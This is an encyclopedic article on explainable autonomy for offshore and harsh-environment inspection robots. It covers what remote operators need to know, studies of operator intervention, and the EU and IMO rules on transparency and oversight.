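# Explainable autonomy for offshore and harsh-environment robots

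## Robots in harsh places and the people who supervise them

Explainable autonomy is a field of robotics research that tries to make the decisions of self-directing robots understandable to the people responsible for them. The branch of it described here concerns robots that inspect offshore platforms, pipelines, the seabed, nuclear plants and other places where explosive gas, radiation or deep water makes human work dangerous or very expensive. The responsible person is the operator, who supervises a robot, usually from a distance, and can redirect or stop it. (The oil industry also uses the word for the company that runs a field.)

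The robot's onboard autonomy software chooses the next action without a human command by switching on behaviours, which are named modes of action such as transit, survey or avoid obstacle. The operator follows the robot through telemetry, the data about its state that it sends back during a mission. Telemetry usually makes it fairly clear what the robot is doing, but it is often much harder to work out why the software chose that action.

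### Robots at work in late 2026

The newest machine on the platforms is ANYmal X, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. ANYbotics began delivering it to the Norwegian energy company Equinor and the chemical company DSM-Firmenich in October 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026). The robot climbs steep stairs, walks along narrow walkways and uses thermal, visual, acoustic and gas sensors to look for leaks, overheating and worn equipment.

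Other legged robots could already do much of that, but the explosion protection is new. Dotson (2026) explains in *ANYbotics begins delivery of legged inspection robot built for explosive atmospheres* that refineries and chemical plants ban ordinary legged robots because a spark or hot surface anywhere in the machine could ignite the surrounding air. ANYbotics therefore sealed the computer and inspection equipment in nitrogen-filled chambers, put flameproof casings around the battery and the twelve leg actuators, and gave the robot conductive feet to drain away static charge. ANYbotics lists the robot as certified under ATEX, the European rules for equipment in explosive atmospheres, for Zones 1 and 2, which cover large areas of oil, gas and chemical plants.

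ANYmal X took longer to reach commercial use than ANYbotics had planned. Wessling (2022), in *ANYbotics opens commercial orders for ANYmal quadruped*, reported that first deliveries were planned for mid-2023. From that year BP, Shell, Petrobras and others ran hundreds of trial missions, onshore and offshore, but ordinary commercial use began only weeks ago. The company's figure of more than 120,000 autonomous inspections a month comes from customers in power, metals and materials who use its existing systems, so it is little evidence of how the new robot will perform offshore.

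Wheeled robots, such as Clearpath's Husky, a common research machine, do similar work on flatter floors.

The standard underwater robot is the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which swims without a cable to a ship. Laursen (2026), in *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*, describes two. In June 2026, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate began using a new HUGIN vehicle, which can dive to 6,000 metres, to map deep seabed. FlatFish, from the Italian contractor Saipem, inspects structures and pipelines up close, taking measurements such as wall thickness. It has passed acceptance tests with Petrobras, which has approved a final phase meant to bring it into full use in the ultra-deep waters off Brazil. Close inspection by AUV seems less established than mapping. Equinor was still arranging trials in June 2026, when it signed a one-year agreement with the survey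 company PXGEO to test Saab's Sabertooth vehicle (*PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials*, Offshore Engineer, 2026).

Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are now used in routine contracts. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre USV owned by the Norwegian company Reach Subsea, received its full Norwegian trading certificate in February 2026. In the same week, the company announced a contract to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of gas pipeline between Norway, Denmark, Germany and the UK, with a crewed ship helping where necessary (*Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified*, 2026).

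On 11 July 2026 the company Flylogix flew a drone from Shetland to Equinor's Statfjord B platform, in Norwegian waters, to survey its methane emissions. The 290-nautical-mile round trip took 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to Cavcic (2026), in *Flylogix expands low-emission methane playbook with cross-border North Sea oil platform drone*.

Nuclear plants pose the same problem. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) cites a robot for inspecting steam generators in nuclear stations and the mobile rescue robots that engineers sent into Fukushima Daiichi after the 2011 accident. The paper groups nuclear and offshore robots together because both keep people out of danger and have a remote operator.

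### Who chooses the next action

Nearly every company in this business calls its robots autonomous, but the word covers at least three arrangements. What the operator still has to do differs between them, and so does how much there is to explain.

Under remote control, a person steers and the robot carries out the commands. If the vessel turns, an operator ashore turned it, so no one needs an explanation from the software. The operator does much the same work as a crew on board, steering and watching the surroundings, and also keeps the communication link working.

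In a pre-programmed mission, people fix the route and the actions before launch. This suits much offshore work. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, describes much of survey and inspection as following planned routes, keeping the sensors over the target and bringing back data that engineers can compare with last year's. ANYmal X similarly carries out inspection rounds scheduled by ANYbotics' Shift software. Operators put their effort into the plan. After launch, they check that the robot is following it and decide whether to abort the mission. Most questions about why the robot did something can be answered by referring to the plan.

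A robot that can change its own plan is harder to supervise. The operator sets a goal and some limits, and the software changes the route or the order of tasks when the battery runs low, an obstacle appears or a sensor fails. The operator must judge choices that no person made, some of which nobody foresaw, and decide whether to leave the robot alone, redirect it or stop it. Explanation matters most in this third arrangement because there may be no script to compare the robot's actions with.

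A robot can operate in all three modes in a day. An AUV might follow its planned lines, autonomously swerve around an abandoned cable, and then be under an operator's direct control while a crew lifts it from the water.

Public descriptions often don't make clear how much a robot decides for itself. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous". Its owner's earlier announcement, Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), described the decisive Norwegian permit as permission to work "entirely through remote operations". The person ashore would have a very different job in each case. A statement that FlatFish completed "fully autonomous" inspections similarly doesn't specify whether the vehicle followed a preset plan or changed the plan itself. Asking which decisions the software may make without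 human approval is more useful than asking whether a robot is autonomous.

### Supervising from a distance

A person standing beside a robot can notice a grinding noise, a puddle, or a ladder left in the way, but a distant operator misses all of these. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues note that a remote robot typically appears as "a moving dot on a screen", which does not show what the robot can do. Citing earlier experiments, they add that people tend to trust remote robots less than robots in the same room.

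The industry describes the situation similarly. Carsten Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, which runs uncrewed and lightly crewed survey ships, so he has an interest in the model's success. Yet in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026), he says that operating ships this way is in many ways more demanding than ordinary seafaring, because people ashore must make decisions from data rather than from what they can see. The data depend on a link that can fail for mundane reasons. Kongsberg Maritime, which designed Reach Remote 1, reports that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas occasionally disrupted the vessel's connection.

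When operators work at a distance, companies are also tempted to give each one more machines, and this is a large part of the economic case. In 2018 Ocean Infinity ran up to six HUGIN vehicles at once from one ship off Australia and surveyed nearly 6,800 kilometres of line in 19.8 days. Reiner reports the company's estimate that this was almost four times as efficient as using a single AUV.

Shore centres for surface vessels are heading the same way. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a Norwegian design in which one crew watches several vessels and normally sees only the most critical information about each. When a vessel runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of it. If several vessels have trouble at once, a second crew takes over some of them. The design makes sense, but the operator may have paid little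 attention to a vessel for the hour before its alert, and must then work out how the problem developed before dealing with it.

Operators are also seldom the people who built the robot, so they may not know, as a designer would, why a vehicle slows down near a wall. They may have had only a short course, and may be looking after a drone, a ground robot and an underwater vehicle that all work differently. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues give the example of an offshore emergency in which one ground robot inspects the scene, a heavier one puts out the fire and a drone photographs the damage. No existing robot could do all three jobs, so the operator had to understand each robot. Robots that learn make this harder, because their behaviour can drift from what the operator was taught.

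Getting the robot back can also be difficult. Haagensen warns that immediate physical intervention is not always possible and that companies must design recovery in advance. The problem may grow with resident AUVs, which stay under water between jobs. Turner (2026), in *Resident AUVs are reshaping vessel demand*, says they allow more frequent inspections with fewer days of ship time. Fewer ship days presumably also mean that a ship is less often nearby to pick up a vehicle in trouble.

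### When an AUV starts to rise

Suppose an AUV is surveying a pipeline at a depth of 80 metres. Halfway along a line, the operator sees from the depth reading that the vehicle has started to rise, though nobody told it to.

An AUV may rise toward the surface for several reasons. It may need a fresh satellite fix, because satellite signals do not reach far under water and the error grows as the vehicle estimates its position from its own movements. It may be climbing over an obstacle. Its battery may be low, or water may be leaking into the hull. The operator should probably do nothing in the first two cases, but a leak requires a recovery crew at once.

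Transparency means showing what the system senses, what it is doing and what it plans to do. A transparent display might show the current behaviour ("go to surface"), the battery level, the sonar picture and the predicted surfacing point. This helps the operator a great deal and may even be enough for an expert. But an operator could see all of this and still not know which item triggered the ascent.

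An explanation tells the operator why the system did something, why it did not do something else, or what would make it act differently. For the rising AUV, it could be one line: the position error has passed its limit, and the vehicle is surfacing for a satellite fix.

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, the report of a 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), includes a stricter definition from one of the seminar's working groups. Roughly, some information E, put into a particular form, is an explanation of a puzzling thing X for a group of people G if and only if working through E makes any representative member of G understand X. A representative member has the knowledge and abilities that one can assume in that group.

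Two consequences follow for the AUV. First, an explanation is always for someone. The vehicle's raw message log may explain the ascent to the engineer who wrote the software but be useless to the operator on shift. A system therefore has to gather the right information and put it into the right form, and it can fail at either. Second, nobody can certify an explanation just by reading it. The test is whether the people it is meant for come to understand, and the working group leaves that test to psychology and the cognitive sciences. Operators can also feel that they understand a decision when the reason they were given is wrong. A separate measure, faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the decision.

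Explanations work partly by changing the operator's mental model of the robot. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues divide this model into a functional part, which covers what the robot does, and a structural part, which covers how it works. An operator with functional knowledge of an AUV knows, for example, that it surfaces now and then during a survey. Structural knowledge includes the fact that position error builds up under water and that the software compares it with a limit. An operator who has both kinds of knowledge can predict the next ascent and will hardly need to ask about it.

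Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator of the rising AUV achieves the first by noticing the depth reading and the second by understanding that the vehicle is surfacing to get a position fix. The third would be realising that it will reach the surface in four minutes, close to a supply ship. A good mental model helps with all three but does not guarantee them, because an operator who knows the vehicle thoroughly may still be looking at another screen.

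Appropriate trust means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong. An operator who stops every unexpected ascent trusts the AUV too little and loses survey time, while one who allows them all will eventually ignore a leak. More trust is therefore not always better, and an explanation that makes the operator calmer about every ascent, including the bad ones, does harm.

### The ORCA Hub

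Much of the offshore research on these questions goes back to one British programme, the ORCA Hub (Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets). The three-and-a-half-year project had a public grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council that ran from 2017 to 2021. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh set out its plans for explanation in a two-page paper, *The ORCA Hub* (Hastie, Lohan and colleagues, 2018).

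The motives were largely commercial. Energy companies expected oil to stay below $50 a barrel, faced large bills for dismantling old North Sea structures, and had an ageing workforce that young graduates were reluctant to join. The industry hoped eventually to run, inspect and maintain an offshore energy field entirely from the shore. Hastie and colleagues argued that companies would not send robots into hazardous places unless users had enough confidence in them, and that explaining the robots' actions and failed plans would build that confidence and "avoid unnecessary aborts".

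They proposed that an operator should be able to question a robot as they would a colleague, and listed four questions: "Why did you do that?", "What are you doing?", "What do you see?" and "What if you do this instead?" The middle two are requests for transparency, while the first and last are requests for explanations, one of a past choice and one of a choice still open. The group already had a prototype to build on, a chat system called MIRIAM.

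On the second question, they wrote that the interface should report what the system is actually doing, "not what it thinks it's doing". For example, if the AUV is rising because it accidentally dropped a weight, its software may still have the survey behaviour switched on. A report drawn only from the software would then show the operator that the survey is going to plan.

The paper stated an aim but gave no figures for how often operators abort missions needlessly, and no evidence yet that explanations reduce the number. The reasoning is plausible, though. When an operator sees the AUV rising and cannot tell whether it is getting a position fix or has a leak, the only option that looks safe is to end the mission and bring the vehicle in. If the cause was routine, that decision wastes part of a survey and the ship time that went with it. A useful explanation must prevent these needless aborts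 without discouraging the ones that a real fault requires.

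## What operators need to know, and for which decisions

People who supervise inspection robots face roughly five decisions: let the robot continue, help it with its present task, change the task, abort the mission, or reject the inspection data. An explanation that settles one of these may be useless for another. For example, an operator who sees an AUV rising unexpectedly can let it continue once they know it is surfacing for a satellite fix. But that explanation doesn't tell them whether the vehicle recorded the last stretch of pipeline in the right place.

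In many sea trials, the main bottleneck is the time people need to understand the vehicle's state, find out why it is performing badly, and decide whether to continue, terminate or modify the mission, according to *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026). The paper, from NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia, bases this claim on experience and gives no timings.

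The table lists the questions behind each decision, using hypothetical but ordinary offshore situations.

| Decision and example | What? | Why? | Why not? | What next? | What if? | How sure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it continue: an AUV rises halfway along a pipeline | Is it surfacing or climbing over something? | Has its position error passed the limit? | Why didn't it finish the line first? | Where and when will it surface? | What happens to the survey if it stays down? | How large is the position error now? |
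| Help it: a legged robot stands still at the foot of a stairway | Is it stuck or waiting? | Is a hose blocking the way? | Why hasn't it taken the other stairs? | Will it try again without help? | Would a new waypoint get it past the hose? | Does it know exactly where it is? |
| Change the task: an AUV drops two survey lines | Which lines has it dropped? | Is the battery low or the current strong? | Why not drop less important lines? | Where is it heading now? | Could it finish if one structure waits until tomorrow? | How good is the battery estimate? |
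| Abort: a leak alarm sounds in an AUV | Is the alarm still on? | Is it water or a bad sensor? | Why hasn't the vehicle surfaced by itself? | Can it reach the surface unaided? | What could ten more minutes cost? | Does a second sensor agree? |
| Reject the data: a pipe wall looks much thinner than last year | Which spot did the robot measure? | Why did it measure from a different angle? | Why didn't it repeat the reading? | Will it pass the spot again? | Would a slower pass give a different figure? | How accurate were the probe and the position? |

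Which questions matter most depends on the decision. A decision to abort depends mostly on the cause and how certain it is, since a leak and a faulty leak sensor can set off the same alarm. "What if" matters most when the operator wants to change the task, and it may be easier to answer than it sounds. Celi and colleagues point out that vehicle health, communication windows, sea conditions and mission aims usually leave only a few workable options for replanning at sea, so the operator may just need a comparison of two or three plans.

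The decision to reject data is easy to overlook because the robot may have behaved correctly. An AUV that stays an extra metre away from a weld to avoid a loose cable is operating safely, but its images of the weld may be spoiled. The operator can repeat the pass in minutes if they learn this while the vehicle is still nearby, but the company may have to send the vehicle out again if an engineer only notices the problem ashore a week later.

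Developers have drawn up similar lists. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) came out of work with SeeByte, which develops autonomy software for AUVs and USVs. The paper includes explanations of why a robot selected its current behaviour, why it changed its plan after something unexpected, and what the alternative outcomes were. The researchers interviewed one of the company's experts in depth to learn how the software chooses a behaviour. Such an interview is a good way to find out which questions the software can answer, but it is weaker evidence of which ones an operator on shift would ask.

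### What operators ask for

Most of the direct evidence comes from researchers asking ship navigators about automatic collision-avoidance systems. The findings apply only partly to AUV operators, who may have neither the radar nor the nearly continuous view of traffic that navigators have.

For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a person would need to know to supervise a collision avoidance system. The resulting list of information had no order of priority, and showing all of it at once would probably overload the supervisor. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) therefore arranged it in layers. They reasoned that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so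 the minimum display shows its decision and planned actions. In their example, the radar screen shows the system's decision to give way with a 12-degree turn to starboard and the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps.

A second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, including which ships the system treats as risks and where it has room to manoeuvre. The last layer adds the input data, with every detected ship and the state of the sensors. This reverses the order in which the system works, from sensors to decision. The reversed order seems right for routine supervision, where operators usually need to know what the system will do next before they need to know why, but less suitable for a leak alarm, where they may first need to know the state of the sensor. The researchers based the order on their own reasoning, although two navigators reviewed the finished displays.

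Navigators' stated preferences fit the idea that the near future matters most. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several displays with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the displays that helped them anticipate what would happen. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decisions, so a display that people like does not necessarily make them better supervisors.

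Automation may also change what operators need to know by changing their job. *From captain to button-presser* (Veitch, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with five operators on ferries that had recently received automated navigation equipment. The operators described a shift into a backup role, in which they pressed a button to start the system and stepped in to stop it when something went wrong. The researchers linked this shift to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and strain within the organisation. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, but if they are common, explanations will have to serve operators who get little practice and pay close attention only once there is trouble. These operators probably need to know what happened over the last ten minutes before hearing why the system took its latest action.

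Seafarers ask for control as well as information. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) studied open-ended answers from 1,009 ship's officers and identified 12 safety challenges for autonomous ships. Aalberg reports a strong feeling among seafarers that people should stay on board and keep oversight and control, so that someone can deal with unforeseen events. A better explanation would not meet that demand if its reader had no power to act.

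The most recent survey is Jirak and colleagues' *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026). Its 66 respondents, who took part between December 2025 and April 2026, were seafarers and nautical students, and about half were captains or officers of the watch. They saw chart images of two possible collisions, one simple and one in crowded water, together with the recommendation of an AI "maritime assistant". The explanation was a set of scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced the recommendation.

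Respondents found the assistant's output easy to follow but disagreed widely about whether the explanations helped them understand its decision. Most said it had not changed what they intended to do. Respondents tended to reject descriptions of the assistant as deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral about statements that expressed trust in it. Their trust was about the same in the simple scene and the crowded one.

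These ratings are weak evidence about whether explanations are useful. The assistant was always right and most respondents had already read the situation correctly, so the survey did not test whether explanations help people notice bad recommendations. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it, and still images are a poor substitute for a ship's bridge.

The written comments are more informative. Some respondents thought the assistant would give young officers confidence, or free up time for them to consider things the assistant could not know about. Others worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, extra alarms, and traffic in which one encounter leads straight into the next. They also feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. The concerns about sensors and GPS are "how sure?" questions, which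 scores for speed and rudder do not help answer.

### How novices and experts step in

Supervisors also differ in how well they already know the robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their robot explored tunnels, but its supervisors, much like inspection operators, watched it remotely on a screen and decided when it needed help.

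The 27 participants were staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on their self-reported backgrounds. Each person supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnels. The screen showed a growing 3D map, the robot's planned path, its camera images and status messages such as errors, but not the reasons for the robot's choices.

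The researchers built a failure into every mission. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in one tunnel, at a dead end in another, and near an obstacle after struggling with a slope in a third. In the fourth, it ran fairly smoothly until late in the mission, then chose a long explored stretch over a shorter unexplored one. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so all participants saw the same events until they intervened. Each participant could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint (a spot on the map for the robot to drive to). The mission then stopped, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to see what the robot would have done.

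Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, reacting to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped moving or was close to a wall. The other two groups waited until nearer the planned failure, apparently because they expected the robot to solve some problems by itself. One intermediate participant allowed it 10 to 20 seconds against a wall, reasoning that it sometimes gets free in that time. A display could give novices this kind of information, which they have no way of knowing themselves.

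Most people at every level placed the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced participants were consistent and pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, which led to detours, and in one tunnel they directed it into the narrow passage. The robot covered significantly more ground after an experienced or intermediate participant intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some reduced the area covered. The experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of a better waypoint.

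The robot did better alone than with human help in the tunnel where it took the wrong turning. Only a few participants noticed the mistake. Asking "why not the other tunnel?" would have been useful, but the robot was still moving and nothing on the screen prompted anyone to ask.

Novices also rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediates, although only 19 of the 27 gave ratings. If operators in the field are similar, those who most need an explanation may not ask for one.

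That is a reason to have the robot initiate communication. All but two participants said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly. Jiang and colleagues report that this preference was clearest among novices, but the difference between the expertise groups was not statistically significant. However, a robot can ask for help only when it detects that it is in trouble. It can measure that it has stalled, but it may not detect anything unusual when it has taken a poor route.

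Only five participants were experienced, and the researchers say they could not find more people who knew the simulator well. The limit of one intervention also shaped the results, because nobody could correct a bad waypoint or learn from seeing its effect. Participants expected difficulties and might have been more patient on a dull eight-hour shift. The statistical tests appear to treat the 108 missions as independent even though each person supplied four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The tunnel used also affected timing more than expertise did. It seems reasonable to believe that novices step in earlier, but not to rely much on the measured size of the gap.

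### The evidence on needless aborts

The ORCA Hub researchers hoped that explanations would prevent unnecessary aborts. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) argue that operators lose trust when an AUV does something they didn't expect, which can cause "unnecessary mission interruptions". They too use the example of a vehicle surfacing for a satellite fix, and note that an experienced operator could think of several possible reasons, while a beginner might not think of any.

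Neither this paper nor the ORCA Hub paper gives figures. Helen Hastie is an author of both, so they are not independent evidence, and the later one also has an author from SeeByte, whose autonomy software it aims to explain. The claim rests on developers' reports for now, because there seem to be no published counts from real offshore missions of how often operators abort, how many aborts are needless, or how many needless aborts follow an unexplained action.

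The nearest field data come from robots on land. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 search missions with real robots, including the tracked type that CSIRO simulated in its tunnel study. In four hour-long missions in caves, the operator drove the robots directly for less than nine minutes in total. The other 12 missions were half an hour long and took place on an outdoor course. Two operators, each with experience of about 100 earlier missions, alternated between missions in which they could redirect the robots and missions in which they could only confirm the objects that the robots had found.

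The robot teams found 90 of 96 objects when an operator could intervene and 81 when they worked alone. Operators mostly steered the search by setting priorities and waypoints, and drove a robot directly for only about two minutes per mission. On one course, a narrow gap held up the autonomous team, but an operator got the robots past it in the matching mission. In another pair of missions, though, the autonomous team found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator.

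Operators rated missions as more demanding when they could redirect the robots. They also took longer to start reviewing the robots' reports of possible finds, with an average delay of 1 minute 43 seconds, against 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene. They had not set out to review reports faster, so the difference may overstate the problem.

After watching the robots work alone, the operators rated them as more competent and trusted them more. But they said the robots' behaviour was not always transparent or understandable, even after successful missions. Experts can apparently supervise a robot well, and come to trust it, without always understanding why it acts as it does. This is weak evidence against the view that unexplained behaviour leads to needless interruptions, because few operators on an ordinary shift know their robots this well, and a half-hour search gives an operator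 little reason to abort.

The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues gives the claim some indirect support, since novices interfered early with no measurable benefit. An experienced participant also thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself with more time. But everyone used the same display, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving the novices reasons would have made them wait. They may have just needed more practice.

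A proper test would compare crews with and without explanations. For every abort, the company would record the operator's reason and check it against what engineers found when they recovered the vehicle. It would also have to count the missions that operators should have stopped but didn't.

### Operators, engineers and investigators

The engineers who open up a recovered vehicle need a different account from the one that helped the operator. Celi and colleagues describe a typical fault at sea as ambiguous rather than catastrophic. The program that runs an instrument may restart, the acoustic link may get worse, and the vehicle may keep losing bottom lock, meaning the sonar that measures its speed over the seabed no longer gets a steady return. The crew could manage any one of these, but together they cast doubt on the vehicle's navigation.

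The operator has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to continue the mission. Celi and colleagues write that operators in this position often need a short account of what changed, what is still normal and which subsystem is limiting the mission. They can usually learn the exact order of events later, unless it affects whether the vehicle can return.

The order of events is central for a maintenance engineer, who has to find out which subsystem changed first, which other changes followed from it, and what to check before the next dive. The evidence is in separate logs whose entries don't line up neatly in time. Engine rooms present a similar difficulty. According to *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, a person has to combine many separate pieces of information to understand the state of the machinery, and a support system has to balance explanation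 against simplicity. A sentence such as "navigation is unreliable because bottom lock is poor" might be ideal for the operator but could mislead an engineer if an electrical fault caused the poor lock.

An accident investigator has to account for the people as well as the vehicle. If the AUV surfaced beneath a supply ship, the investigator would want to know what the vehicle sensed, which condition triggered the ascent, what the operator's screen showed at that moment, and who had the authority to stop the ascent. Any explanation on the screen would be evidence of what the operator had reason to believe, but not proof of why the vehicle rose. If the screen showed a satellite fix as the reason while the log recorded a leak alarm, that mismatch might help explain the operator's decision.

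Investigators therefore need time-stamped copies of the raw data and of every message, including those the operator never opened. The vehicle and the control room have to record this material on every mission, because nobody knows in advance which one will end in an accident, but little of it belongs on the operator's screen. Some transparency standards likewise set separate requirements for investigators and everyday users.

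## What laws and standards require operators to be told

Rules for autonomous machines can require a company to show the operator information, record it, explain the machine's decisions, and let a person intervene. A company can often meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Explanation is the least regulated of the four, and as of December 2026 no binding rule seems to require the maker of an offshore inspection robot to tell its operator why the robot did something.

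The rules that apply depend mostly on where the robot works. The law treats a legged robot on a platform as a machine and a USV as a ship, but an AUV fits neither category well.

### Robots on platforms

The main law for the legged robot is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to the corrected dates listed by IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy. For a few more weeks, manufacturers work under the older directive, which has no clause about explaining a machine's actions.

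The new clause is in Annex III, among the ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and ...", to operators in a comprehensible manner.

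This requirement covers only planned actions, so it doesn't help an operator who wants to know why a robot turned back ten minutes ago. It also depends on the term "self-evolving", which is missing from the regulation's main list of definitions. A robot that keeps learning on the job clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one qualifies if its engineers trained it in simulation and then froze the software. A planner built from hand-written rules probably doesn't qualify, even if it can rearrange a whole mission without asking anyone and its operator may need the reason just as badly.

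Another part of Annex III covers the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that maintain their own essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, these machines need a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and give limited orders. The information must provide "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, but the requirements do not mention reasons for the machine's actions.

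The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Participants in the CSIRO tunnel study helped a stuck robot by placing a waypoint, which doesn't appear to be a permitted order. A company that wants operators to redirect its robot would presumably have to offer a separate remote-control mode. The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so on a strict reading, a robot would have to halt whenever a steel wall cut off its radio link.

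The duty to record is more precise, but it serves regulators and does not give operators access to the data. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. The European Union requires this record "exclusively" to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

The regulation does not cover seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units or the machinery installed on board them. A robot on a fixed platform is therefore covered, but coverage on a floating production ship may depend on whether a machine that walks around counts as "installed". An AUV is probably excluded as a vessel or a means of transport on water, though this could be disputed because it carries neither people nor cargo. Nuclear robots are excluded only if compliance might undermine the nuclear safety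 of the installation, so many are presumably covered. The regulation does not apply directly in British waters.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes broader duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, how it can provide information that helps explain its output.

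Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep these logs for at least six months.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a reason for each decision. The Act gives a right to an explanation to people affected by certain decisions, but not to the person supervising the system.

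None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk body, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the real effect will depend on the content of those requirements. Robot makers therefore can't yet know exactly what they will have to give operators.

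Under the usual test for AI built into a product, an offshore robot's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component and the robot must have an outside conformity assessment. The European Union now defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience, performance or other purposes unrelated to safety doesn't count.

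In a legged robot, learned software that detects people and stops the legs would probably be a safety component, and software that chooses the order in which to read gauges would not. Stair-climbing software is harder to classify, because a falling robot could injure someone. ATEX, the explosion-safety law, is still on the list of product laws to which the AI Act applies directly, so a robot like ANYmal X might come under Articles 13 and 14 after all if its AI counts as a safety component under ATEX.

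A robot could also be high-risk because of its use. The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That might cover a system that looks for leaks on a gas pipeline, but it probably doesn't cover an AUV mapping the seabed. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may settle some doubtful cases (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

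Where the AI Act applies directly, a type of system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so older models may remain exempt for years.

### Uncrewed ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

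The code covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main international safety convention, which means those of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). A 24-metre USV such as Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly far smaller. The resolution adopting the code invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels "as far as practicable" (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). Most survey USVs therefore come under the code only if a government chooses to apply it. AUVs fall outside it because they are not surface ships.

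Each remote operations centre should have a certificate for every ship it operates. Its operators should receive sufficient, accurate and timely information. They should know the state of their link to the ship, which systems they can control, where control currently lies, and when the ship has left the conditions it was designed for. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Such reviews could slow the industry's move towards giving each operator more vessels.

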